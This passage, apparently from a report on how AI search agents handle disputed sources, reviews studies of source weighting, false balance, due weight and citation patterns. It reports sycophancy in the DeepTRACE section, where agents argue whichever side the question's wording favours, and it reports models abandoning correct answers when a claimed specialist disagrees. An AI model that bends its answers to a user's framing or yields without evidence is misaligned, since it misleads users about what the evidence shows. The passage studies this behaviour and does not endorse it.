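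Defenders of equal weight have a good reply. Suppose you consider a friend as good a judge as you are, but whenever you disagree, you think you are 70% likely to be right. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude, without checking any answers, that you had been right about 70 times and were the better judge. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* holds that equal weight, "or something in the neighborhood", must be correct. Kelly's advice is also hard to follow, since someone who has misread the evidence usually thinks she has read it properly.

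The reply is most persuasive when neither side can investigate further, as with the horse race. A search agent can often rerun a calculation or open the trial report that the other source relied on, and it should do so before splitting the difference.

### What current models can work out for themselves

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each.

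The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. The corrected solutions matched Astra's answers. An agent that deferred to the physicists' original solutions would have given wrong answers.

Web access made little difference to most of the agents. Astra solved 46 problems without it, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Agents sometimes made mistakes because they relied on a source. With web access, Opus took the starting values for one problem from a related paper instead of using the different ones given in the question, a mistake it didn't make offline. Two weaker models found a paper on a five-dimensional version of a problem and used its formulas for the four-dimensional version without adapting them.

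The strongest agents hardly seem like novices at calculations like these. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade models' answers and found that the best models were close to the top of leading physics benchmarks, some of which had faulty grading. But how well the policy works depends heavily on the model following it. In Chandra and colleagues' test, two open-weight models with web access did less well: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21.

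### From calculable questions to contested ones

All 50 problems had answers the researchers could check, and physicists already knew the techniques for solving them. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems and point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question and worked out which calculation would answer it. Models seem less reliable when a problem departs from published work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *PHYRD* (2026) includes 43 problems that change the conditions of a published theory. Without tools, five models fully solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. Tools helped four of the models, but conceptual errors persisted.

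On a contested question, people often agree on the calculations but disagree about what they show. The philosopher Neil Levy gives the example of recessions and deaths in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. But there is also evidence that total deaths tend to fall during recessions. A model could reproduce every figure in these studies and still be unable to work out what would have happened without the recession.

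Levy uses such cases to argue that novices can't reliably choose between experts. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgment on a question outside her field, and they generally regard such judgments as unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who picks a winner between two experts is doing the same thing with even less preparation. Goldman's tests don't help the novice, because applying each one requires knowledge of the field. For example, scientists constantly rely on one another's work, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether they rely on it too much.

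He concludes that people use these tests to extend the trust they already have. Whether someone trusts a professor from a major university depends on whether they already trust the major universities.

The charge of trespassing is weaker against an agent that performs at expert level in the field. But two of Levy's points still apply. If honest specialists who know all the evidence can't agree, a capable outsider probably can't settle the matter either. And a model learns from its training text what a good argument looks like, so it may judge a new argument by whether it resembles the ones presented there as sound.

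Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the judge can build on whatever both sides accept. This suggests that an agent using the policy can look for the exact point where the two sides disagree. The agent may be able to say who is right if they disagree over a calculation or a trial that one side overlooked, but its skill at calculation won't help much if they disagree over how far to trust a whole type of study.

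### When the agent should give up its own answer

An agent that forms its own view also needs to know when to abandon it. Tang and Lin (2026) tested this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* on 1,989 yes-or-no questions: 890 in medicine, 299 in science and 800 in law. Each question came with an excerpt meant to settle it, taken from a study's abstract or a contract.

A model answered from the excerpt, and the researchers then asked it to reconsider in three separate ways. They mentioned no disagreement, told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, or told it that an assistant specialising in the field had done so. The other assistant gave no reasons and the excerpt stayed the same, so any difference came from the disagreement or the assistant's stated expertise.

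Whether reconsidering helps depends on which answers the model changes. Let a be the share of its first answers that are right, h the share of right answers it reverses, and b the share of wrong answers it reverses. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer always corrects it. The model therefore gains (1 − a)b and loses ah:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

This is positive only if

b ÷ h > a ÷ (1 − a)

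For a model that starts at 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so to improve, it must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. If it reverses a tenth of the right answers, it loses nine and has to correct nine of its ten mistakes to stay at 90%. If it reverses more than a ninth of the right answers, its accuracy falls even if it corrects every mistake.

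The table shows the results when the dissenting assistant had the specialist label. The first five models answered the full set of questions. The last four are newer and answered up to 250 questions with somewhat different prompts.

| Model | First answers right | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | b ÷ h | Needed to break even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
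| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
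| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Every model was more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, but only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to become more accurate overall. It reversed only seven answers in 249 questions, correcting four and getting three newly wrong, so the gain could easily be chance. It is clearer that Opus hardly ever reversed a right answer.

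The specialist label caused only part of the damage. GPT-4o-mini gave up 16.9% of its right answers to the supposed specialist and 10.0% to the anonymous assistant, and the label cost it about 5 points of accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed slightly more answers with the label, but its accuracy was about the same either way. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.4 points more accurate with the label than without it. (A later section covers other experiments with authority labels.)

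The other assistant in this experiment always gave the opposite answer, whether the model was right or wrong, so its dissent carried no information (its likelihood ratio was 1). A real specialist would disagree more often when the model was wrong. With the reversal rates in the table, GPT-4o-mini's revisions would raise its accuracy if the specialist's errors were independent of its own and the specialist was right more than about 80% of the time. An agent that always adopted the specialist's answer would gain only if the specialist was more accurate than the agent. An agent that is right 90% of the time therefore has little reason to switch when a source of unknown reliability merely contradicts it, though it may have good reason to reread the evidence.

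Tang and Lin also ran a version in which the dissenting assistant gave a two-sentence argument. Even when the argument was identical, the specialist label raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models and by an average of 2 points in the four newer ones. The arguments also persuaded the models, including when they were bad. GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% accuracy, corrected 70% of its mistakes and abandoned 27.7% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by 19.7 points. It was about 2.5 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, but it needed to be about 11 times as likely to avoid losing accuracy.

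This is direct evidence against letting GPT-4o-mini judge arguments, although it is a small model from 2024. When the dissent came without reasons, telling models to revise only if the excerpt supported the change cut the number of right answers they abandoned from 171 to 76 across three models. When the dissent included an argument, the instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a little and made no significant difference to the four newer models.

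None of these tests gave the model new evidence, a case Tang and Lin leave to future work. New evidence is usual in a web search, where a page that contradicts the agent may report a trial the agent hasn't seen. The break-even rule still applies, but new evidence can make an agent far more selective about when it changes its answer, because a good trial is more likely to contradict a wrong answer than a right one. A search agent should therefore check whether a page that disagrees with it reports data or only states a conclusion.

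### The seven pages under this policy

Pages B to E repeat A's argument, so an agent that judges arguments has only three to read. If it finds nothing wrong with any of them, it has no reason to change the estimate it got by counting independent sources, which was a 20% chance that the drug lowers mortality.

The agent might find a flaw, though. Suppose A compared patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and doctors had mostly prescribed it to healthier people. A would have reported fewer deaths whether or not the drug worked, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1. Or suppose F and G both stopped counting deaths after three months, too soon for the drug to have any effect. They would have found no reduction in deaths even if the drug worked.

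| What the agent finds | Odds for yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 4 ÷ 4² = 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| A flaw that makes A's answer worthless | 1 ÷ 4² = 1 to 16 | 0.06 |
| A flaw that makes F's and G's answers worthless | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the agent overrules a health agency and a research group, and it is right to do so if the flaw is real. If the agent has misread the two studies, it will report an 80% chance that the drug works when the evidence supports only 20%. An agent that is half sure of the flaw should put the probability that the drug works at 50%. It can often improve this estimate by searching for a reply from F or G, or for specialists who have raised the same objection.

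## Report the dispute and leave the verdict to the reader

An agent that judges the arguments itself may mistakenly see a flaw in a sound argument and repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. Under the sixth policy, the agent tells the reader who holds which view and why, but doesn't say who is right. Newspapers and encyclopedias often handle disputes this way.

### The case for withholding a verdict

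One reason to leave the verdict to readers is respect for their judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to respect a user's "right to reach their own conclusions". Readers may also know things that the agent doesn't. Suppose a drug's main trial enrolled nobody over 70. An 82-year-old who learns this has a reason to discount the trial, but she may never learn it if the agent only tells her that the drug works.

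Scale also matters, because a widely used agent with a mistaken opinion can mislead millions of people in the same way, while a doctor with one misleads only her own patients. Anthropic warns that Claude nudging people towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" and make people's opinions too alike.

Suppose a million people ask an agent the same yes-or-no question, and the agent has an 80% chance of being right. If everyone adopts its verdict, 800,000 people are right on average, but there is a 20% chance that all million are wrong. If the agent only describes the dispute, and each person then independently has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, about 600,000 will be right almost every time.

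If each person is deciding whether to take a drug, it is better for the agent to give a verdict, because 200,000 more people choose correctly on average. In a referendum it is better to let readers decide, because by Condorcet's jury theorem the majority is then almost certain to be right, compared with an 80% chance when everyone follows the agent. But the readers aren't fully independent, since they have all read the same agent's account. If it left out an important trial, they may all make the same mistake.

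The argument about values would apply even to an agent that never got a fact wrong. An oncologist can estimate that a drug adds two months of life, and an economist can estimate what else a health service could buy with the money. Neither has any special authority on how much two months for one patient should count against hip replacements for several others. An agent can use credentials, track records and trials to choose between experts on the facts, but not to determine whose priorities are correct.

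This doesn't make every moral question open. Almost everyone agrees that slavery is wrong, and an agent that presented this as a live dispute would misdescribe what people think. Moral philosophers may be better than most people at spotting a bad argument about values, even if nobody has to accept their conclusions. Many disputes that seem to be about values are also partly factual. People who disagree about a minimum wage often disagree about how many jobs it would eliminate, and the agent can help answer that question.

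### What AI companies and the US government ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. The first version, from 2024, listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don’t try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI used the heading "Seek the truth together" and told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. The newer wording leaves more room for an agent to disagree with a user, because two people can seek the truth together and still try to change each other's minds.

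Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, and it should try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Businesses that build on Claude can switch off the balanced treatment for some purposes, such as debate practice.

But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to withhold its verdict on everything. It tells Claude to disagree with experts when Claude has good reason to, and to match its confidence to the evidence even where official bodies take another position. It also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. An agent that has good evidence for an answer but lists both sides to avoid complaints would be guilty of this. A reader might find it hard to tell this apart from listing both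 sides because the evidence is evenly split, which would not be cowardice.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI", which directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and should not favour "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example, though people who support those policies wouldn't call them a dogma. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to decide which views are ideological and which information is reliable.

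That November, as the administration stepped up its campaign, Anthropic described how it trains Claude for political even-handedness. According to Fortune (2025), the company wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth". This seems reasonable for two parties' tax plans. But on whether vaccines cause autism, it would mean giving as much space to the claim that they do as to the dozens of large studies that have failed to support it.

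### False balance

Journalists call this mistake false balance, and experiments suggest it changes what people believe. In a 2013 study by the communication researchers Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke, people who read a news article presenting both sides of the vaccine-autism controversy were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism than people whose article presented only the evidence against a link. Those who read both sides were also more likely to think experts were divided.

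Adding a sentence about how many experts are on each side may not be enough. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler gave people the numbers of experts who agreed and disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. The comments made it harder for them to distinguish claims on which experts largely agreed from claims on which they were split.

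Neither researcher tested answers from a search agent, but an agent that quotes one expert from each side gives its readers much the same material. On a question like climate change, where nearly all experts agree, giving each side one quotation misrepresents the field, even if both quotations are accurate.

### Due weight

To avoid false balance, Wikipedia requires articles to cover each view in proportion to its support among reliable sources, a rule it calls due weight. Its article on the Earth, for example, doesn't give equal space to the belief that the planet is flat. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the rule as including major viewpoints that are easy to cite and significant minority views with prominent advocates whom editors can name. They think this may be too restrictive for language models. They also warn that a model can be so neutral that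 it misrepresents how opinion is distributed, and they want models to explain how well supported each position is.

Due weight largely solves the problem of false balance, but the agent then has to decide which sources are reliable and which of them to count separately. The first three policies gave different answers to that question, and they produce very different reports on the seven pages:

| How the agent allocates space | Space for "yes" | Space for "no" |
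|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each side | 50% | 50% |
| By number of pages | 71% | 29% |
| By number of original sources | 33% | 67% |
| Official bodies only | 0% | 100% |

An agent can follow due weight conscientiously and produce any of the last three rows, so it must still defer to some sources about which views deserve space. For example, if the agent classes the CDC's rewritten page on autism as reliable because of its web address, due weight requires it to treat a link between vaccines and autism as a serious possibility.

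A defender can reply that deciding what to include is easier than deciding who is right, and that mistakes about inclusion do less harm. An agent that overrates source A gives it too much space, but the reader can still see what F and G found. This is a good reply when the agent misjudges how much space a view deserves, but a weaker one when the agent leaves a view out, because the reader won't know that anything is missing.

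### Whether readers check the sources

The policy assumes that readers will do some of the research themselves. An agent may read twenty pages in a few minutes, but a reader who wants to decide between the two sides may have to open several of those pages herself, and people often use a search agent to avoid doing that.

In a 2025 experiment, Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with or without citations and asked how much they trusted the answers. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Clark and colleagues, who cite the experiment, take this to suggest that users rarely check whether a source matches the claim. Ding and colleagues also recorded who checked the citations and found that those people trusted the answers less.

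The result undermines the idea that citations are enough to let readers judge for themselves, though it doesn't show that nobody checks them. A patient choosing a treatment probably has more reason to open a source than someone in an experiment. But many readers will see only the agent's summary of each side, so its wording and the order of the arguments may decide what they conclude. An agent that withholds a verdict can still influence readers this way, and that influence will be harder to notice than a stated opinion.

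### One-sided answers in DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often search agents mention both sides. They asked nine systems 303 questions through the systems' public websites and reported the results as of August 2025. Of these, 168 came from ProCon, a nonpartisan website about public controversies. The wording leaned towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

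GPT-5 split each answer into statements and sorted them by whether they agreed with the slant of the question, disagreed with it or were neutral. The researchers called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. They called a one-sided answer overconfident if GPT-5 gave its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. The table shows the results for five deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and for GPT-5's ordinary web search. The last column covers all 303 questions.

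| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |

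The test was easy, since an answer needed only one sentence for the other side to pass. Lack of space can't explain the failures. GPT-5 deep research averaged about 142 statements per answer, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions included nothing for the other side. Perplexity's ordinary search did worse than its deep research. It gave one-sided answers to over 83% of debate questions and used a very confident tone in more than 90%.

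The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. GPT-5 deep research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy. A more charitable reading is that someone who asks for the reasons against a policy wants to hear those reasons. Either way, the wording of the question determined which side the user heard, and a user who didn't notice that her question was slanted would come away more confident than the evidence justified.

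The researchers didn't check whether the answers were right, and a one-sided answer can be correct. An agent asked why vaccines don't cause autism would score better if it added an argument that they do, even though that would be false balance. The figures also describe systems from August 2025, which their makers have since replaced with more capable models.

The last column matters for readers who do want to check. For every system except GPT-5 deep research, at least half of the relevant statements had no support in any source the system listed. These figures are rough because a language model judged the support, and its judgments correlated only moderately (0.62) with human annotators' judgments. The researchers also couldn't retrieve about 15% of the linked pages because of paywalls or dead links, and readers would probably have the same trouble.

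### How ConflictScore measures unacknowledged disputes

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare an answer with the sources the agent was given. A language model splits the answer into individual claims and labels every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. One measure is the share of claims that at least one source supports and at least one contradicts. The other is the average, across all claims, of

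contradicting sources ÷ (supporting sources + contradicting sources)

Lower scores are better on both. A source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, so mentioning both sides in one sentence can lower an answer's score.

For each of 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, the researchers gave three models web passages that disagreed and asked for a three-paragraph report. With a plain prompt, 51% of the claims by GPT-5.4-mini, 53% by GPT-5.4-nano and 54% by Qwen3-32B had sources on both sides. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered these figures by less than two percentage points. Detailed rules about attributing claims and noting conflicts did no better overall, and raised Qwen's figure to 56%.

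The way the reports were scored may partly explain this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that models ignore instructions to be balanced. Liu and colleagues point out that a balanced report may contain the sentence "A reports X; B reports Y", as this policy requires. If the program splits that sentence into two claims, a source contradicts each one, and the report scores badly.

The measure also favours the answer with four reprints behind it. Five of the seven pages support the flat claim that the drug lowers mortality and two contradict it, so its ratio is 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. The flat claim that it doesn't has a ratio of 0.71. Without the reprints, the ratios would be 0.67 for yes and 0.33 for no. A sentence reporting both findings would score zero in either case, as long as the program kept it whole. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all sources as equally reliable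 and suggest adding weights, but someone would again have to judge the sources.

Pointing out conflicts can also help a model get the answer right. Liu and colleagues gave models two-choice questions about common misconceptions, with ten search results per question. They then told the models which of their claims had sources on both sides and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence raised it to 86.8%. On the questions with conflicts, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only five of its 171 right ones.

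Most models were far less selective when another assistant merely contradicted them, as the previous section described. The difference is probably that the conflict reports led the model back to evidence it had overlooked. Returning to the evidence didn't always help. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said otherwise.

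### The seven pages under this policy

A good answer to the user's question about the drug might read:

> Sources disagree about whether this drug lowers mortality. One original report concludes that it does, and four other websites carry the same text, so they aren't separate evidence. A national health agency and an independent research group each conclude that it doesn't lower mortality. The main things to compare are how each study chose its patients, how long it followed them and who paid for it.

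The agent would link each conclusion to its source and fill in the details mentioned in the last sentence. The answer already depends on some judgment, since the agent had to recognise the reprints and decide to point them out. An agent that wrote "five sources say yes and two say no" would also report the dispute accurately, but it would give most readers the wrong impression.

Even the good answer leaves out the 20% probability that the agent got by counting independent sources, which would be useful to readers. Without it, some readers will work out that two sources outweigh one, but others will pick the side they already favoured. The agent could add that the evidence so far points towards no and explain why, and readers could still disagree. If the agent had found serious flaws in all three studies, the probability would return to 50% and it would have no verdict to give.

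If the user then asks whether the drug is worth its side effects, the agent can tell her how common and severe they are, but the answer also depends on how much she would mind them.

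## Which sources search agents cite in practice

Researchers have counted millions of search agents' citations since 2025, and the counts don't closely match any of the six policies. An agent that deferred to official bodies would mostly cite government and professional pages, for example, and one that reported disputes would cite sources on each side. Which sources an agent cites depends heavily on which company runs it, what language the user writes in and which publishers allow the company's crawler.

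### News citations in spring 2025

Yang studied 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and can pick the better answer. The conversations date from March to May 2025 and involve 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, so the results describe systems well over a year old. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 9% were to news outlets. The share was about 19% for OpenAI's models and 8% for Google's and Perplexity's.

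Yang measured how concentrated these news citations were with the Gini index. If U is the number of outlets, xᵢ the number of citations to outlet i, and x̄ the average number per outlet, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2U²x̄)

The index is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single outlet gets them all. Four outlets with one, one, one and seven citations have an index of 0.45.

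| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Most-cited site | reuters.com (22.8%) | indiatimes.com (4.3%) | bbc.com (3.2%) |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Perplexity's citations have a higher Gini index than Google's, even though its top 20 outlets receive a smaller share of citations. Perplexity's models cited 1,430 different outlets, many of them only once or twice, which raises the index.

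The leaning scores come from a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to US voter records. A score of −1 means mainly Democrats share an outlet's links, and +1 means mainly Republicans do. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. Because the scores describe an outlet's American audience, they can be misleading for foreign outlets. El País, Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC all count as left-leaning, and together they supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning citations.

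The tiny share of right-leaning outlets is harder to explain away, but it doesn't have to come from a political preference. Yang's quality scores combine ratings from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and other raters on a scale from 0 to 1, and Yang counts anything above 0.5 as high quality. NewsGuard tends to give right-leaning American sites lower scores, as an earlier section described. An agent that chose outlets by such ratings would cite few right-leaning ones even if it ignored politics.

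Content deals may also affect which sources agents cite. By spring 2025, OpenAI had announced deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios, Time, The Atlantic, Le Monde and the owner of El País. All seven outlets are among the ten its models cited most, but citation counts can't show whether the deals caused this.

Yang also examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets significantly predicted which answer won. Longer answers tended to win. This doesn't rule out small effects, and few of the questions were about politics. But training models on choices like these would probably do little to make them cite better outlets.

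### AI answers and ordinary search results

A search agent's citations partly reflect the search engine behind it, so several groups have compared AI answers with ordinary search results for the same queries. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing. Most of the queries came from topics trending in July and August 2025. On average, the AI systems cited 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing listed 10.3 on their first page. Of all the sites that appeared, 37% appeared only in AI answers.

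The sources leaned left on average in all eight systems, including Google and Bing, according to Media Bias/Fact Check. The AI systems' citations were slightly less concentrated than the ordinary search results. So neither the lean that Yang found nor heavy concentration is unique to AI.

Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 to compare ordinary Google results with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its results. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of pages the lists share by the number of different pages across both. For example, two lists of nine pages that share three have an overlap of 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2.

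The average overlap in sources was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews, although Google makes all three. Randomness explains some of the difference, but not most of it. Running the same query twice gave an overlap of 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary Google search to cite government and educational institutions, and more likely to cite Google-owned sites such as YouTube. Their first source was also less likely to come from one of the 1,000 most popular websites. It did so for 40.0% of queries in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini, compared with 52.7% in ordinary search.

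Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that both other systems used, including the New York Times, the BBC, Nature and Reuters. All 21 had told Google, through a file on their websites, not to use their pages for Gemini. OpenAI's models cited Reuters more than any other news source. Its absence from Gemini's answers reflects Reuters' decision to opt out, not how Gemini would rank its reporting.

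Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search. Aral, Li and Zuo (*The Rise of AI Search*, 2026) ran 11,372 queries across 243 countries and found that AI Overviews do. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) found the opposite. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) scored individual health pages on criteria such as whether they name a qualified author or reviewer.

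| Researchers | Queries | AI Overviews' sources compared with ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | Many topics, 2024 and 2025 | Less credible |
| Grossman and colleagues | US politicians | Slightly less credible: 11.4% had questionable ratings, against 10.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, March and April 2026 | More credible |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | Slightly worse on four of six criteria, no different on two |

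Differences in how the studies measure credibility explain some of the disagreement. Aral and colleagues had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites, and they grouped sites of medium credibility with those of low credibility. Xu and colleagues gave each site a numerical score because broad categories can put a careful newspaper and a partisan one in the same class. A single site can also shift the average. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, Wikipedia made up 32% of appearances by rated sites, and its score was slightly below the midpoint of the scale, so a system that cites Wikipedia more often will look less credible.

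The findings conflict, and the gaps are small for politicians and health, so it is too early to conclude that AI Overviews generally cite worse sources than Google's ordinary results. The evidence on site popularity also conflicts. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews link to the top 1,000 sites more often than ordinary results do, and Grossman and colleagues found the opposite.

### Shopping and technical questions

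Many audits consist mostly of product questions, which reveal little about how an agent handles a dispute. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and ordinary results had an overlap of 0.08 for product searches and 0.24 for debate questions, so an average over both describes neither well.

In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Google 300 questions about consumer electronics. Independent media and review sites supplied 65% of Claude's sources, 57% of GPT-4o's and 41% of Google's. Social media and forums supplied 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. When the user wanted to buy something, 52% to 68% of the AI systems' citations were to companies' own sites. Relying on a company's site is reasonable for checking a price, but would be a poor way to find out whether the company's drug works.

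The AI systems also cited newer pages than Google did. The median page cited about cars was 148 days old for Claude, 162 for GPT-4o, 217 for Perplexity and 493 for Google, although the researchers could date only 43% to 73% of the pages. For electronics, the medians ranged from 62 days for Claude to 130 for Google. A preference for new pages helps someone choosing a phone, but it can backfire on a contested question, as the CDC's page on autism showed.

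Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, put 614 queries to the websites and apps of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They analysed 160,860 citations:

| Type of site | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| News media | 28.8% |
| Specialist industry sites | 24.1% |
| Social media and independent creators | 16.4% |
| Companies' own sites | 12.9% |
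| Online shops | 7.6% |
| Encyclopedias | 5.7% |
| Government | 4.5% |

The lead researchers work for the research institute of Aidso, a tool for monitoring AI search, and they designed the study around brand visibility. The overall shares therefore depend on commercially slanted queries. The differences between fields are more informative. Government sites received 14.7% of citations on law, 8.2% on health care and 5.2% on finance, compared with 1% to 4% in most consumer fields. This is only weak evidence of deference to official bodies where their statements matter most, because governments also publish far more pages about law than about hotels, and that alone could produce the difference.

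### Health questions

Health questions are a better test of the first policy, deferring to official bodies, because national agencies and hospitals publish advice on most of them. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's ordinary top five. The Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on academic health systems and government services, which is the opposite of what that policy would require.

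AI Overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of the questions where a poor answer could do the most harm, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. The difference was smaller among short questions, which are more like ordinary searches.

Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected responses to 1,920 health queries from 12 countries in May 2026. In the United States, AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, ahead of the Mayo Clinic, the CDC and the World Health Organization. Across all the countries, though, the most-cited YouTube channels for English queries belonged to hospitals and health systems, led by Mass General Brigham with 53 citations. The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel, had 20. On Baidu, the Chinese search engine, an independent medical site was cited most, followed by Baidu's own encyclopedia.

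The language of a question also affects which authorities an agent cites. When Zha and Chang asked questions from South Korea, 2.7% of the cited sites were Korean if they asked in English, and 36.4% if they asked the same questions in Korean. In Japan, switching from English to Japanese raised the local share from 16.6% to 57.5%. English queries from Nigeria brought up almost no Nigerian sites (0.2%), though the researchers identified local sites by their web addresses and would have missed a Nigerian hospital with a .com address. An agent that always deferred to health agencies might therefore give two people in Seoul advice from different countries' agencies if one asked in English and the other in Korean.

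ChatGPT cites official bodies on health. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) lists 119 citations of 25 government sources, including 33 citations of Britain's National Health Service, 16 of America's CDC and five of the World Health Organization.

Researchers have paid much less attention to scientific controversies outside medicine. Agnoli and colleagues list science, politics and conspiracy theories among the subjects to audit next.

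### Political and debate questions

Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. Of the AI Overviews, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Opening that way gives the reader a verdict, even if some of the answers presented the other side further down.

The researchers also asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Both AI systems cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than ordinary search did. AI Overviews made more use of the New York Times, Politico and the Associated Press. Gemini made more use of Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans, and of Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. (The section on copied, partisan and planted pages returns to sources of this kind.)

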